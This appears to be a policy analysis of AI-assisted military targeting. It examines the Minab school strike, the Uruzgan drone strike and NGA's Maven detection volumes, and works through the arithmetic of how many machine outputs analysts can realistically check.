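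The United States' classification of the building as an Iranian naval facility was an old mistake. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

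Nobody has established that an analyst accepted a wrong machine output. Claude was part of the system that suggested targets, but no published finding shows that software put the school on the list or labelled it a naval site. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained. Three senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in Minab, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failure.

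Even if software did recommend the school, a conscientious analyst might not have caught the error. If the software had taken the label from the database, an analyst who compared the two would have found that they matched, because both came from the same old entry. Only an independent source, such as a recent satellite image or the 2019 note, could have exposed the mistake. More time would have helped an analyst who knew where to look, but not if the analyst's tools could not open the system containing the note.

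The war's pace could explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but not why the note went unread from 2019 until the war began. American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which people check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the step on the first day of a new campaign. Time pressure contributed to the deaths if someone skipped vetting to keep up with the schedule, but it probably did not if the vetters did their work and had access only to the old entry.

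A shortage of specialists may have mattered more than the pace of that week. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the programme that produced Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Having too few people to review too many sites is a form of heavy task load, though it lasts for years and has no deadline. Shanahan still believed that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

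Some commentators have linked such deaths more directly to speed and automation. Marijan argues that as AI shortens the time for targeting, human judgement risks becoming a procedure instead of real reflection. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them. Experiments partly support both arguments, but the known facts about Minab fit a simpler account, in which a correct warning existed but never reached the people choosing targets.

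Some targeting experts hope that more automation would prevent another case like Minab. Software could compare each target with public map services and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a flag might have shown that the "naval facility" in Minab was a school. But the flags would also be new machine outputs for someone to check. If the software flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each flag took 15 minutes to resolve, reviewers would need 12.5 extra hours in the first day, which a small team could manage. If it flagged half of the targets, reviewers would need 125 hours and might begin to dismiss flags unread.

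### Overload without a classifier

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, in central Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew at a base in Nevada and video analysts in Florida watched the same footage, and the analysts sent their observations by text message. An American special forces team was a few miles from the convoy, and everyone feared that the vehicles carried Taliban fighters on their way to attack it.

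No software labelled the people in the video. The analysts in Florida reported seeing children, which should have raised doubts about the whole interpretation. The crew questioned the report, and over the following hours the description changed from children to adolescents. The ground commander who approved the strike believed that the vehicles carried only men of fighting age.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. In January 2011, Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported in the New York Times that Air Force and Army officials now saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been monitoring the video while taking part in dozens of text and radio exchanges, and had not paid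 enough attention to the reports of children.

The transcript of the crew's conversation, which the Los Angeles Times published in 2011, also supports the explanation that the crew argued against the warning because they were certain they were watching an enemy. They doubted that children would be out at that hour and complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report weapons. People that certain might argue against a warning even when they have very few messages to answer. Officials may also have had a reason to prefer overload as an explanation, since it places more of the blame on how the work was arranged than on the people who did it.

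Both causes probably contributed. The crew had three hours of video and enough time to look at it, but several people were talking and typing at once, and fear of an imminent attack made delay seem dangerous. These conditions resemble the laboratory experiments with several tasks more than those that allowed a few seconds per image.

The 2010 Uruzgan strike is roughly comparable to the condition without an aid in an experiment. Overloaded people lost or dismissed evidence against their first interpretation, although no machine had suggested that interpretation. So when a similar failure happens in a unit that uses a detector, the detector is not necessarily the cause. A single strike cannot show whether a detector would have made such a failure more likely.

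It is also hard to say whether a detector would have helped the crew or misled them further. If it had marked two figures as children and kept the mark on the screen, it might have preserved a warning that was lost among the messages. But if it had counted 21 adult men, it would have reinforced the mistake, and a crew already looking for fighters would have had little reason to question the count.

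### The September 2026 hearing and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control. Critics there warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the hearing on AI and human rights that the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. CNN published its story about the Chinese ship two days after the hearing, so the witnesses were not responding to it.

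The warning is that if a person must approve each strike in 20 seconds without access to the sources, the approval satisfies the rule that a human decides but involves very little verification. The Gaza officers' testimony describes that situation. The hearing itself offered more argument than evidence about how often it occurs.

Military leaders answer that speed also protects people. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to an aircraft's cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying towards a missile battery cannot wait for an analyst to find a second source. The aircraft and its crew may be lost if a warning is late, whereas a false warning may lead to a detour. Passing on warnings unchecked is therefore the right policy unless false alarms become so common that pilots ignore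 them.

How much checking an output deserves depends on what may happen during the delay. A suspected naval facility that has stood in one place for years will usually still be there in an hour, so waiting an hour loses little, while a mistake may kill a school full of children. General claims about the value of speed tend to group such fixed targets with cases where delay matters more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for instance, told a Senate committee in April that AI's advantage applied to any number of capabilities, including battlefield awareness and targeting cycles, as Good Morning America (2026) reported.

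Another defence is that some data would otherwise go unexamined. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, as saying that his forces had often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. If he is right, the realistic alternative to an unchecked detection is often no detection, and it is unfair to compare AI with a careful analyst who has plenty of time. This is a good reason to let software search the material, but not a reason for a commander to bomb what the software finds before anyone has looked at it.

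Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May that AI can sift large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately (Stanley, 2026). But he said this was not enough while analysts had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Better integration could speed up both checking and targeting, and it might have brought the 2019 note about Minab to the people choosing targets.

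Whether integration increases checking depends on how an organisation uses the time it saves. In a sworn declaration, Stanley said that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That figure measures output, and judging whether the faster process left time for verification would also require knowing how many targets reviewers rejected or corrected in that period.

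David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He says the important question is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Critics of fast targeting could accept that standard. The disagreement is over whether people still exercise judgement when a system gives them hundreds of recommendations and the schedule assumes they will approve nearly all of them.

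Kane and Chaudhry welcome much of the Pentagon's effort to remove obstacles to AI, but they object to the speed of adoption more than the speed of targeting. A January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that models which produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer to them too much. They also expect operators to learn to distrust a model whose failures no one has mapped, and to bypass it. Both problems arise because operators don't know the model's error rate. People who have had a model for three weeks have little basis for deciding which outputs to check when time is short.

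### Failures without a denominator

The number of articles about the Chinese ship makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them retell one CNN report. That report relied on four anonymous people, and each detail came from only some of them. Two described the preparations to board, for example. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Anonymity is understandable when people risk prosecution for talking, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a source saw the events or only heard about them, and whether the source has an interest in blaming the software.

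Journalists also learn mainly about failures, and failures alone cannot show that pressure causes them. Suppose a command handles 9,000 machine outputs in busy weeks and 1,000 in quiet weeks, and 1 in 1,000 leads to a serious error in both. A reporter who uncovered all ten errors would find that nine happened in busy weeks, even though pressure had not changed the error rate.

Nobody has published the figures that would correct for this, which are counts of the machine outputs that analysts checked and found to be right or rejected before they did harm. Dividing the one notorious error in Iran by 13,000 targets would not give a useful error rate, because no one knows how many other targets were wrong. Some mistakes never come to light. For example, a man killed in Gaza because software confused him with someone else may remain in the records as a militant.

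The four episodes also rest on very different kinds of evidence, and each lacks a different record.

| Episode | Main public evidence | What would show whether pressure mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Four anonymous sources in one news report | The analyst's deadline, and a log of the sources the analyst opened |
| Gaza target lists | Six anonymous officers, and the military's denial | Approval times and files opened, on busy and quiet days |
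| School in Minab | News reports of what investigators found | Whether anyone requested vetting, and how long the reviewers had |
| Uruzgan | A military investigation and the crew's transcript | Similar missions with fewer messages to handle |

The oldest case has the best evidence, partly because the military released its investigation. Official inquiries could produce similar evidence about the recent cases. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the ship report and the Minab strike, and to look for other serious, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) likewise want members of Congress to question defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

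The DoD Inspector General's list of evaluations (2026) includes a classified joint study, dated 10 February 2026, of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven into its work. The agency's analysts interpret satellite images, so the study may contain some of the most relevant evidence on how people handle machine detections.

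## Data volume against analyst hours

A stronger claim than the one about deadlines is that machines now produce so many outputs that analysts have to accept most of them unchecked, even on a quiet day. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) publishes some of the best figures on how much its software produces, which help in assessing this claim.

No agency could check every machine output with the analyst hours it has. Analysts don't necessarily accept the outputs they leave unchecked, because they may never use them. If nobody opens a detection stored in a database, an error in it usually does no harm.

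### Published figures on data and staff

Two American systems share the name Maven. NGA Maven uses computer vision to find objects in images and video, and Maven Smart System, the platform that US forces used in the Iran campaign, shows those detections on a map. As NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026) gave Congress several official figures in *National Security Space Programs*. As its director, Whitworth (2025) gave others in a speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Unofficial figures appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, and in a book review by Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Both pieces and a short item from GZERO Media (2026) draw on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

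| What the figure counts | Figure | Source | Official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections reaching NGA | "Millions" a day (2025) | Whitworth | Yes |
| Unclassified images delivered to users | Over 325 million (2025) | Markham | Yes |
| NGA staff | Over 15,000 (2026) | Markham | Yes |
| Active users of NGA Maven | Over 30,000 (2026) | Markham | Yes |
| Time one analyst would need to review a day of images from Maxar's satellites | 85 years (2022) | CSIS | No, a company's estimate |
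| Data sources feeding Maven Smart System at US Central Command | 179 (2024) | CSIS | No, Manson's reporting |
| Targets Maven Smart System can process in a day | About 1,000, rising to 5,000 with language models | GZERO Media | No, Manson's reporting |
| Possible targets that a US Army corps passed to Ukraine in a day | 70 on some days, 267 at most | Kraus | No, Manson's reporting |

Several of these numbers are easy to misread. The 325 million figure counts images delivered to users, so it doesn't show how many new images arrive. Whitworth gave the same number for 2024. The 15,000 staff include people who don't interpret images, and neither official said how many do. The Ukraine figures cover what one American corps sent and exclude the video that Ukraine's own drones collect.

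Maxar sells satellite images, so it has an interest in stressing how many it takes. If the 85 years in its estimate are working years of 225 days, keeping up with the images would take about 19,000 analysts every day, more than NGA's entire staff. But many of the images presumably show cloud, open sea or places that interest nobody.

The trend in data volume per analyst is clearer than the totals. In an interview on Audioboom, Whitworth said that the data from space had grown substantially over 15 years while the number of people interpreting it had not. Analysts sorted 40 per cent more imagery in a single year with help from computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. If the same people did that work in the same hours, their average time per image fell by 29 per cent.

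Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* quotes Whitworth as expecting collection from space to rise "precipitously" over eight years. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has added more than 200 of them in recent years. NRO (2026) expects such growth to exceed what human operators can handle, though "operators" may mean the people who run the satellites rather than those who study the images.

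Open-source work also produces large numbers, but they are harder to trust. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes a Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, that claimed to have recorded more than 100,000 military movements in a few days from ship and flight data. Spending one minute on each would take a person nearly 1,700 hours. The company was advertising its services, and analysts told the newspaper that such firms may overstate their abilities.

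### How much a team can check

The share of outputs that a team can check depends on four numbers:

*share checked = analysts × minutes each ÷ (outputs × minutes per check)*

Suppose ten analysts each have 360 minutes a day for checking, their software makes 20,000 detections a day, and each check takes 3 minutes. Checking every detection would take 60,000 minutes a day, but the analysts have 3,600. They can check 1,200 detections, or 6 per cent. Checking them all would take 167 analysts.

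That 6 per cent is enough to learn how good the detector is. If 5 per cent of its detections are wrong and the analysts choose their 1,200 at random, they will find about 60 errors. They can then estimate the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence:

*1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,200) = 0.012*

The other 18,800 detections still contain about 940 unidentified errors.

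The precision of the estimate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of detections. The same 1,200 checks would measure the error rate of 2 million detections almost as well, but would leave about 100,000 errors uncorrected. The estimate will be too low if analysts miss errors. If they catch 70 per cent, they will find 42 of the 60 errors in the sample and put the error rate at 3.5 per cent instead of 5. An overall rate can also hide a higher error rate in some conditions, and the sample may include too few of those images to measure it precisely. If only 100 of the sampled images show snow and the detector is wrong on 30 per cent of them, the estimate for snow could be off by 9 percentage points.

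NGA's "millions" of detections a day means at least 2 million. Spending three minutes on each would take 100,000 hours, more than the 90,000 available if all 15,000 employees, including those who aren't analysts, spent six hours a day checking. A five-second look at each would take about 2,800 hours, or six hours from each of about 460 people. The volume is therefore too large for staff to check every detection properly, but not too large for them to glance at each one.

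The ten analysts in the example could spend 10.8 seconds on each of their 20,000 detections, which is close to the longer time limits in the image experiments. They would catch more errors this way than with 1,200 full checks if they spotted more than 6 per cent of the errors at a glance. But if they wrongly rejected one in a hundred correct detections, they would lose 190 of them.

Some streams of machine outputs are smaller than this. Whitworth said that NGA's Maritime Safety Office sorts 1,100 automated messages a day. Nine people could check them all if each message took 3 minutes.

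The number of items also falls between detection and decision. On the busiest day, checking the 267 possible targets for Ukraine at 15 minutes each would have taken 67 hours, or a day's work for about 11 analysts. At the same rate, the 5,000 targets a day that Maven Smart System can reportedly process would take 208 analysts. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that the most active military commands have 120 or 130 NGA staff on site. If 130 people did nothing else, they could spend about 9 minutes on each of the 5,000 targets. The commands also have their own analysts.

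At the stage where errors do the most harm, the number of outputs does not by itself prevent checking. Checking also depends on how many people an organisation assigns and how fast it wants to work. Whitworth said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. He also said the Army aims for units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

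Software can give analysts more time for checking as well as more things to check. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in an interview that before such systems people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was not citing a measurement. If his figures were right, an analyst working a 360-minute day would have had about 11 minutes for analysis, and software that raised the share to 30 per cent would increase that to 108 minutes.

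### Unseen, glanced at, sampled or checked

An output that enters a queue can meet one of four fates:

- *Discarded unseen.* The detection stays in a database and no person opens it.
- *Approved at a glance.* An analyst looks for a few seconds and accepts it.
- *Checked by sample.* The team examines a random part of a batch and accepts or rejects the whole, as Israeli officers said the army did with Lavender's list of names.
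- *Checked in full.* An analyst verifies this particular output.

Organisations discarded material unseen long before they had AI. According to CSIS, drone cameras outnumbered the trained analysts available to watch their footage during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed some of it. Leaving most of a detector's detections unchecked is no worse than leaving the whole video unwatched, as long as nobody acts on the unchecked detections.

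People can rely on outputs they never open in two ways, though. The first is by skipping the images in which the software found nothing. An analyst who does this accepts that those images are empty, and this is the omission error that data volume makes hardest to avoid. Sampling gives little protection if misses are rare. If one "empty" image in 1,000 contains a missile launcher, a random check of 1,200 images has a 30 per cent chance of missing every launcher.

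The other arises when software uses the outputs of other software. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst who reads that lorry traffic at a depot has doubled is relying on hundreds of detections that nobody has checked. Random errors may barely affect the trend, but if the detector mistakes snow-covered containers for lorries, traffic will appear to rise every winter.

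The evidence that people approve outputs at a glance comes mostly from individual accounts. One officer told Manson he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson thinks the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. But a rapid "accept" may be reasonable for an obvious tank in an open field.

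CSIS describes a more careful arrangement, in which analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that AI produces, and Maven Smart System lets them do this quickly. But that responsibility does not guarantee a thorough review, and analysts could confirm a label quickly after either a proper check or a glance.

### What the American rules allow

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets policy for the US intelligence agencies. Its directive on the use of AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), holds staff responsible and accountable for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. Staff must also be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings "when appropriate". The directive gives analysts the authority to check outputs but doesn't require them to check every one. An analyst with 2,000 detections in the day's queue is allowed to reject any of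 them but has time to examine only 120.

The directive comes closest to requiring sample checks, because agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. Agencies may waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, normally within three days.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which govern the reports that analysts write, require them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including accuracy, age and possible deception by an adversary. The standards, which the director approved again in June 2023 according to the government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, do not mention AI. To describe the quality of a detection, an analyst needs to know the detector's error rate, which a random sample can provide. But the analyst would still have to look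 at a particular tank to check whether it is an inflatable decoy.

The same standards require analysis to be timely, and ODNI wants analysts to apply them in a way that suits the production timeline. An analyst with ten minutes may therefore check less than one with a week and still comply. Each agency must also evaluate some of its finished reports against the standards. Reviewers could find that a report cited a machine output without describing its reliability, but by then someone may have acted on the report.

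According to ExecutiveGov, a separate standard covers how reports cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. A citation helps a reader find the source of a claim, but it isn't evidence that the writer opened that source.

NGA also releases some products that no person has reviewed. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth describes a template that labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The template distinguishes products in which a machine interpreted the image from those that a machine only distributed. ODNI's directive requires such a notice when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or security prevents it. NGA can therefore comply with the rules when it releases an unreviewed product.

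Whitworth said that the label lets commanders, the defence secretary and the president assess the product and perhaps ask further questions. This leaves the reader to decide whether to check it. A commander who receives a labelled product during a battle probably has less time than an NGA analyst, and less skill in reading images. The label does at least keep readers from assuming that an expert has examined the product. Readers of the false report about the Chinese ship had no reason to doubt that one had.

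He also made an exception for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, which he said may need a person to double-check the model. In his 2025 speech he described warning, targeting and safety as the core of what NGA does, so if the agency applies the exception strictly, people will review most of its important work. But he said only that these areas "may need" a check, so the agency could still issue an unreviewed warning when time is short.

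Another safeguard is to evaluate the model itself instead of its outputs. NGA has begun to accredit AI models against legal, ethical and technical criteria, and Whitworth announced the first two accreditations in May 2025. Users can learn from accreditation how a model performed in tests, but not how it performs after an enemy repaints its vehicles.

### Manual review and disconnected software

In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at NGA, writes that American imagery analysts still mainly scan images, identify objects and assess changes by hand. She rejects the idea that unchecked acceptance of machine outputs is already normal. Analysts treat automation as advice, even when a model outperforms people working alone. Agencies teach them to validate their conclusions personally and hold them accountable for judgements that may lead to military action.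 Pierson thinks this accountability encourages manual validation.

This is the best direct evidence against the claim about volume, because Pierson knew the workforce from the inside. However, Pierson wants agencies to adopt computer vision much faster, so has a reason to stress how little has changed, and does not count how many outputs analysts check. Markham told Congress that automated tools do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work, which would leave most of it to people, but he did not say whether anyone reviews the automated part.

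Pierson and the officer who kept pressing "accept" may both be right, because they describe different jobs. Pierson writes mainly about intelligence analysts who put their judgement into a report, while the officer was selecting targets with a system designed for speed. A rule or habit that keeps people checking the machine's outputs in one job may not exist in the other.

Pierson also recommends reversing the present arrangement, so that machines make the first pass by default and agencies reserve manual scanning for cases that require and can justify it. This would free many hours for interpretation, but an analyst who wanted to search an image without a prompt from the software would have to defend the time. Under the cost-benefit rule, that added burden counts against checking.

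A large volume of outputs can also lead people to dismiss them. Doctors often click past the warnings in prescribing software, and security staff often close alarms without investigating, because so many turn out to be false or unimportant. According to Kraus, special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's first detection software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong.

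*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, mentions that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. That is 1,000 false boxes over 100 square kilometres. An analyst would need 83 minutes to dismiss them at five seconds each, or 50 hours to check them at three minutes each. The analyst might reasonably hide the boxes, or set the software to show only those with high confidence scores. Either step would also hide the boxes around some real vehicles.

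Data volume therefore makes people stop examining outputs one at a time, and what they do instead depends on how often the detector is wrong. They will tend to accept the outputs of a detector that is wrong 5 per cent of the time and ignore those of one that is wrong 60 per cent of the time. A unit that runs both detectors can make both mistakes on the same day.

### Checking the outputs that matter most

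A team that can check only 6 per cent of its outputs does not have to choose them at random. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's Maven software already directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 detections in the example could lead to some action, such as a warning or a strike, and that the error rate is the same throughout. The ten analysts can check all 1,000 in 3,000 minutes of combined work, which leaves time for 200 random checks among the rest. If they catch every error in the detections they check, they will find about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The day's outputs will still contain about 940 errors, the same number as if all 1,200 checks had been random, but none will be among the detections that could lead to action. With 1,200 random checks, about 47 errors would have remained in that group.

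With only 200 random checks, however, the team's estimate of the detector's error rate on routine outputs could be off by 3 percentage points instead of 1.2. That loss of precision seems small if the alternative is acting on 47 false detections.

The greater difficulty is telling in advance which outputs matter. If the software labels a missile launcher as an ordinary lorry, the detection goes into the routine pile, where it has about a 1 per cent chance of being checked. Ranking by abnormality has the same weakness, because an error that makes something look normal also keeps analysts from checking it. An adversary who knows the ranking can exploit this by making military vehicles resemble civilian ones.

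An output's importance can also change after the analyst has dealt with it. A routine database entry may become the basis for an attack years later, as in Minab. A team could reduce this risk by checking outputs again when someone proposes to act on them. The team would need a record of which detections went into each report, and someone with time to check them even though time is shortest at that point.

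### Checking one model with another

A second model could examine all 20,000 detections in minutes and send the analysts only those where it disagrees with the first. This would help less if the two models made the same mistakes.

Suppose first that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The first model makes 1,000 errors, and the second flags 80 per cent of them as wrong. It also mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the 19,000 correct detections. The analysts therefore receive 1,750 flagged detections, of which 800 are real errors and 950 are false alarms. They have time to check 1,200 and find about 550 errors, nine times as many as in a random sample of the same size.

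Now suppose that the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 600 of the 1,000 images the first model gets wrong. It gives a different answer on 80 per cent of the other 400, so the analysts receive 320 errors and the same 950 false alarms. They can check nearly all of these, but they find only about 300 errors.

| How the ten analysts use their 3,600 minutes | Errors found, of 1,000 | Errors left |
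|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 60 | 940 |
| Outputs that lead to action, then random checks | 60 | 940, all in routine outputs |
| Disputes, if the models' mistakes are unrelated | About 550 | About 450 |
| Disputes, if the models share 60 per cent of mistakes | About 300 | About 700 |

More analysts would not solve the problem, because they would only work through the disputes faster. Even if they checked every one, the share of errors that survived would be

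*shared errors + (1 − shared errors) × (1 − share of the others disputed) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68*

A better second model could reduce the last term to zero, but it would still leave the 60 per cent of errors that both models make.

Two models can fail together for many reasons. They process the same blurred image. They may also have been trained on the same examples, since Pierson reports that labelled military images are scarce and that secrecy scatters them among agencies. When an adversary introduces new camouflage or modifies a vehicle, every model trained on older images may misidentify it. Two language models that draw on the same outdated database will both repeat its outdated facts.

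The Pentagon had little choice of other language models to check one model's output against. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one supplier, Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first of its kind to run on classified networks. A second copy of the same model is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on those networks. Models from different suppliers should share fewer errors, though they may have learned from much of the same public text.

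Checking a detection with a different sensor can help more than checking it with a different model. Radar does not depend on sunlight or paint, so a detection in a radar image is fairly independent of one in a photograph. Pierson notes that targeting already requires validation across sensors, conditions and time. But a second sensor may not have covered the right place, and collecting a new image takes hours that a busy team may not have.

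Shared errors are also harder for people to notice, because agreement between two models looks like confirmation. In the second example, 680 wrong detections that both models had accepted would reach the analysts. A team could guard against this by reserving some of its checks for outputs on which the models agree. In this example, a random sample of 200 such outputs would contain about seven errors, enough to warn the analysts that the second model was missing many errors.
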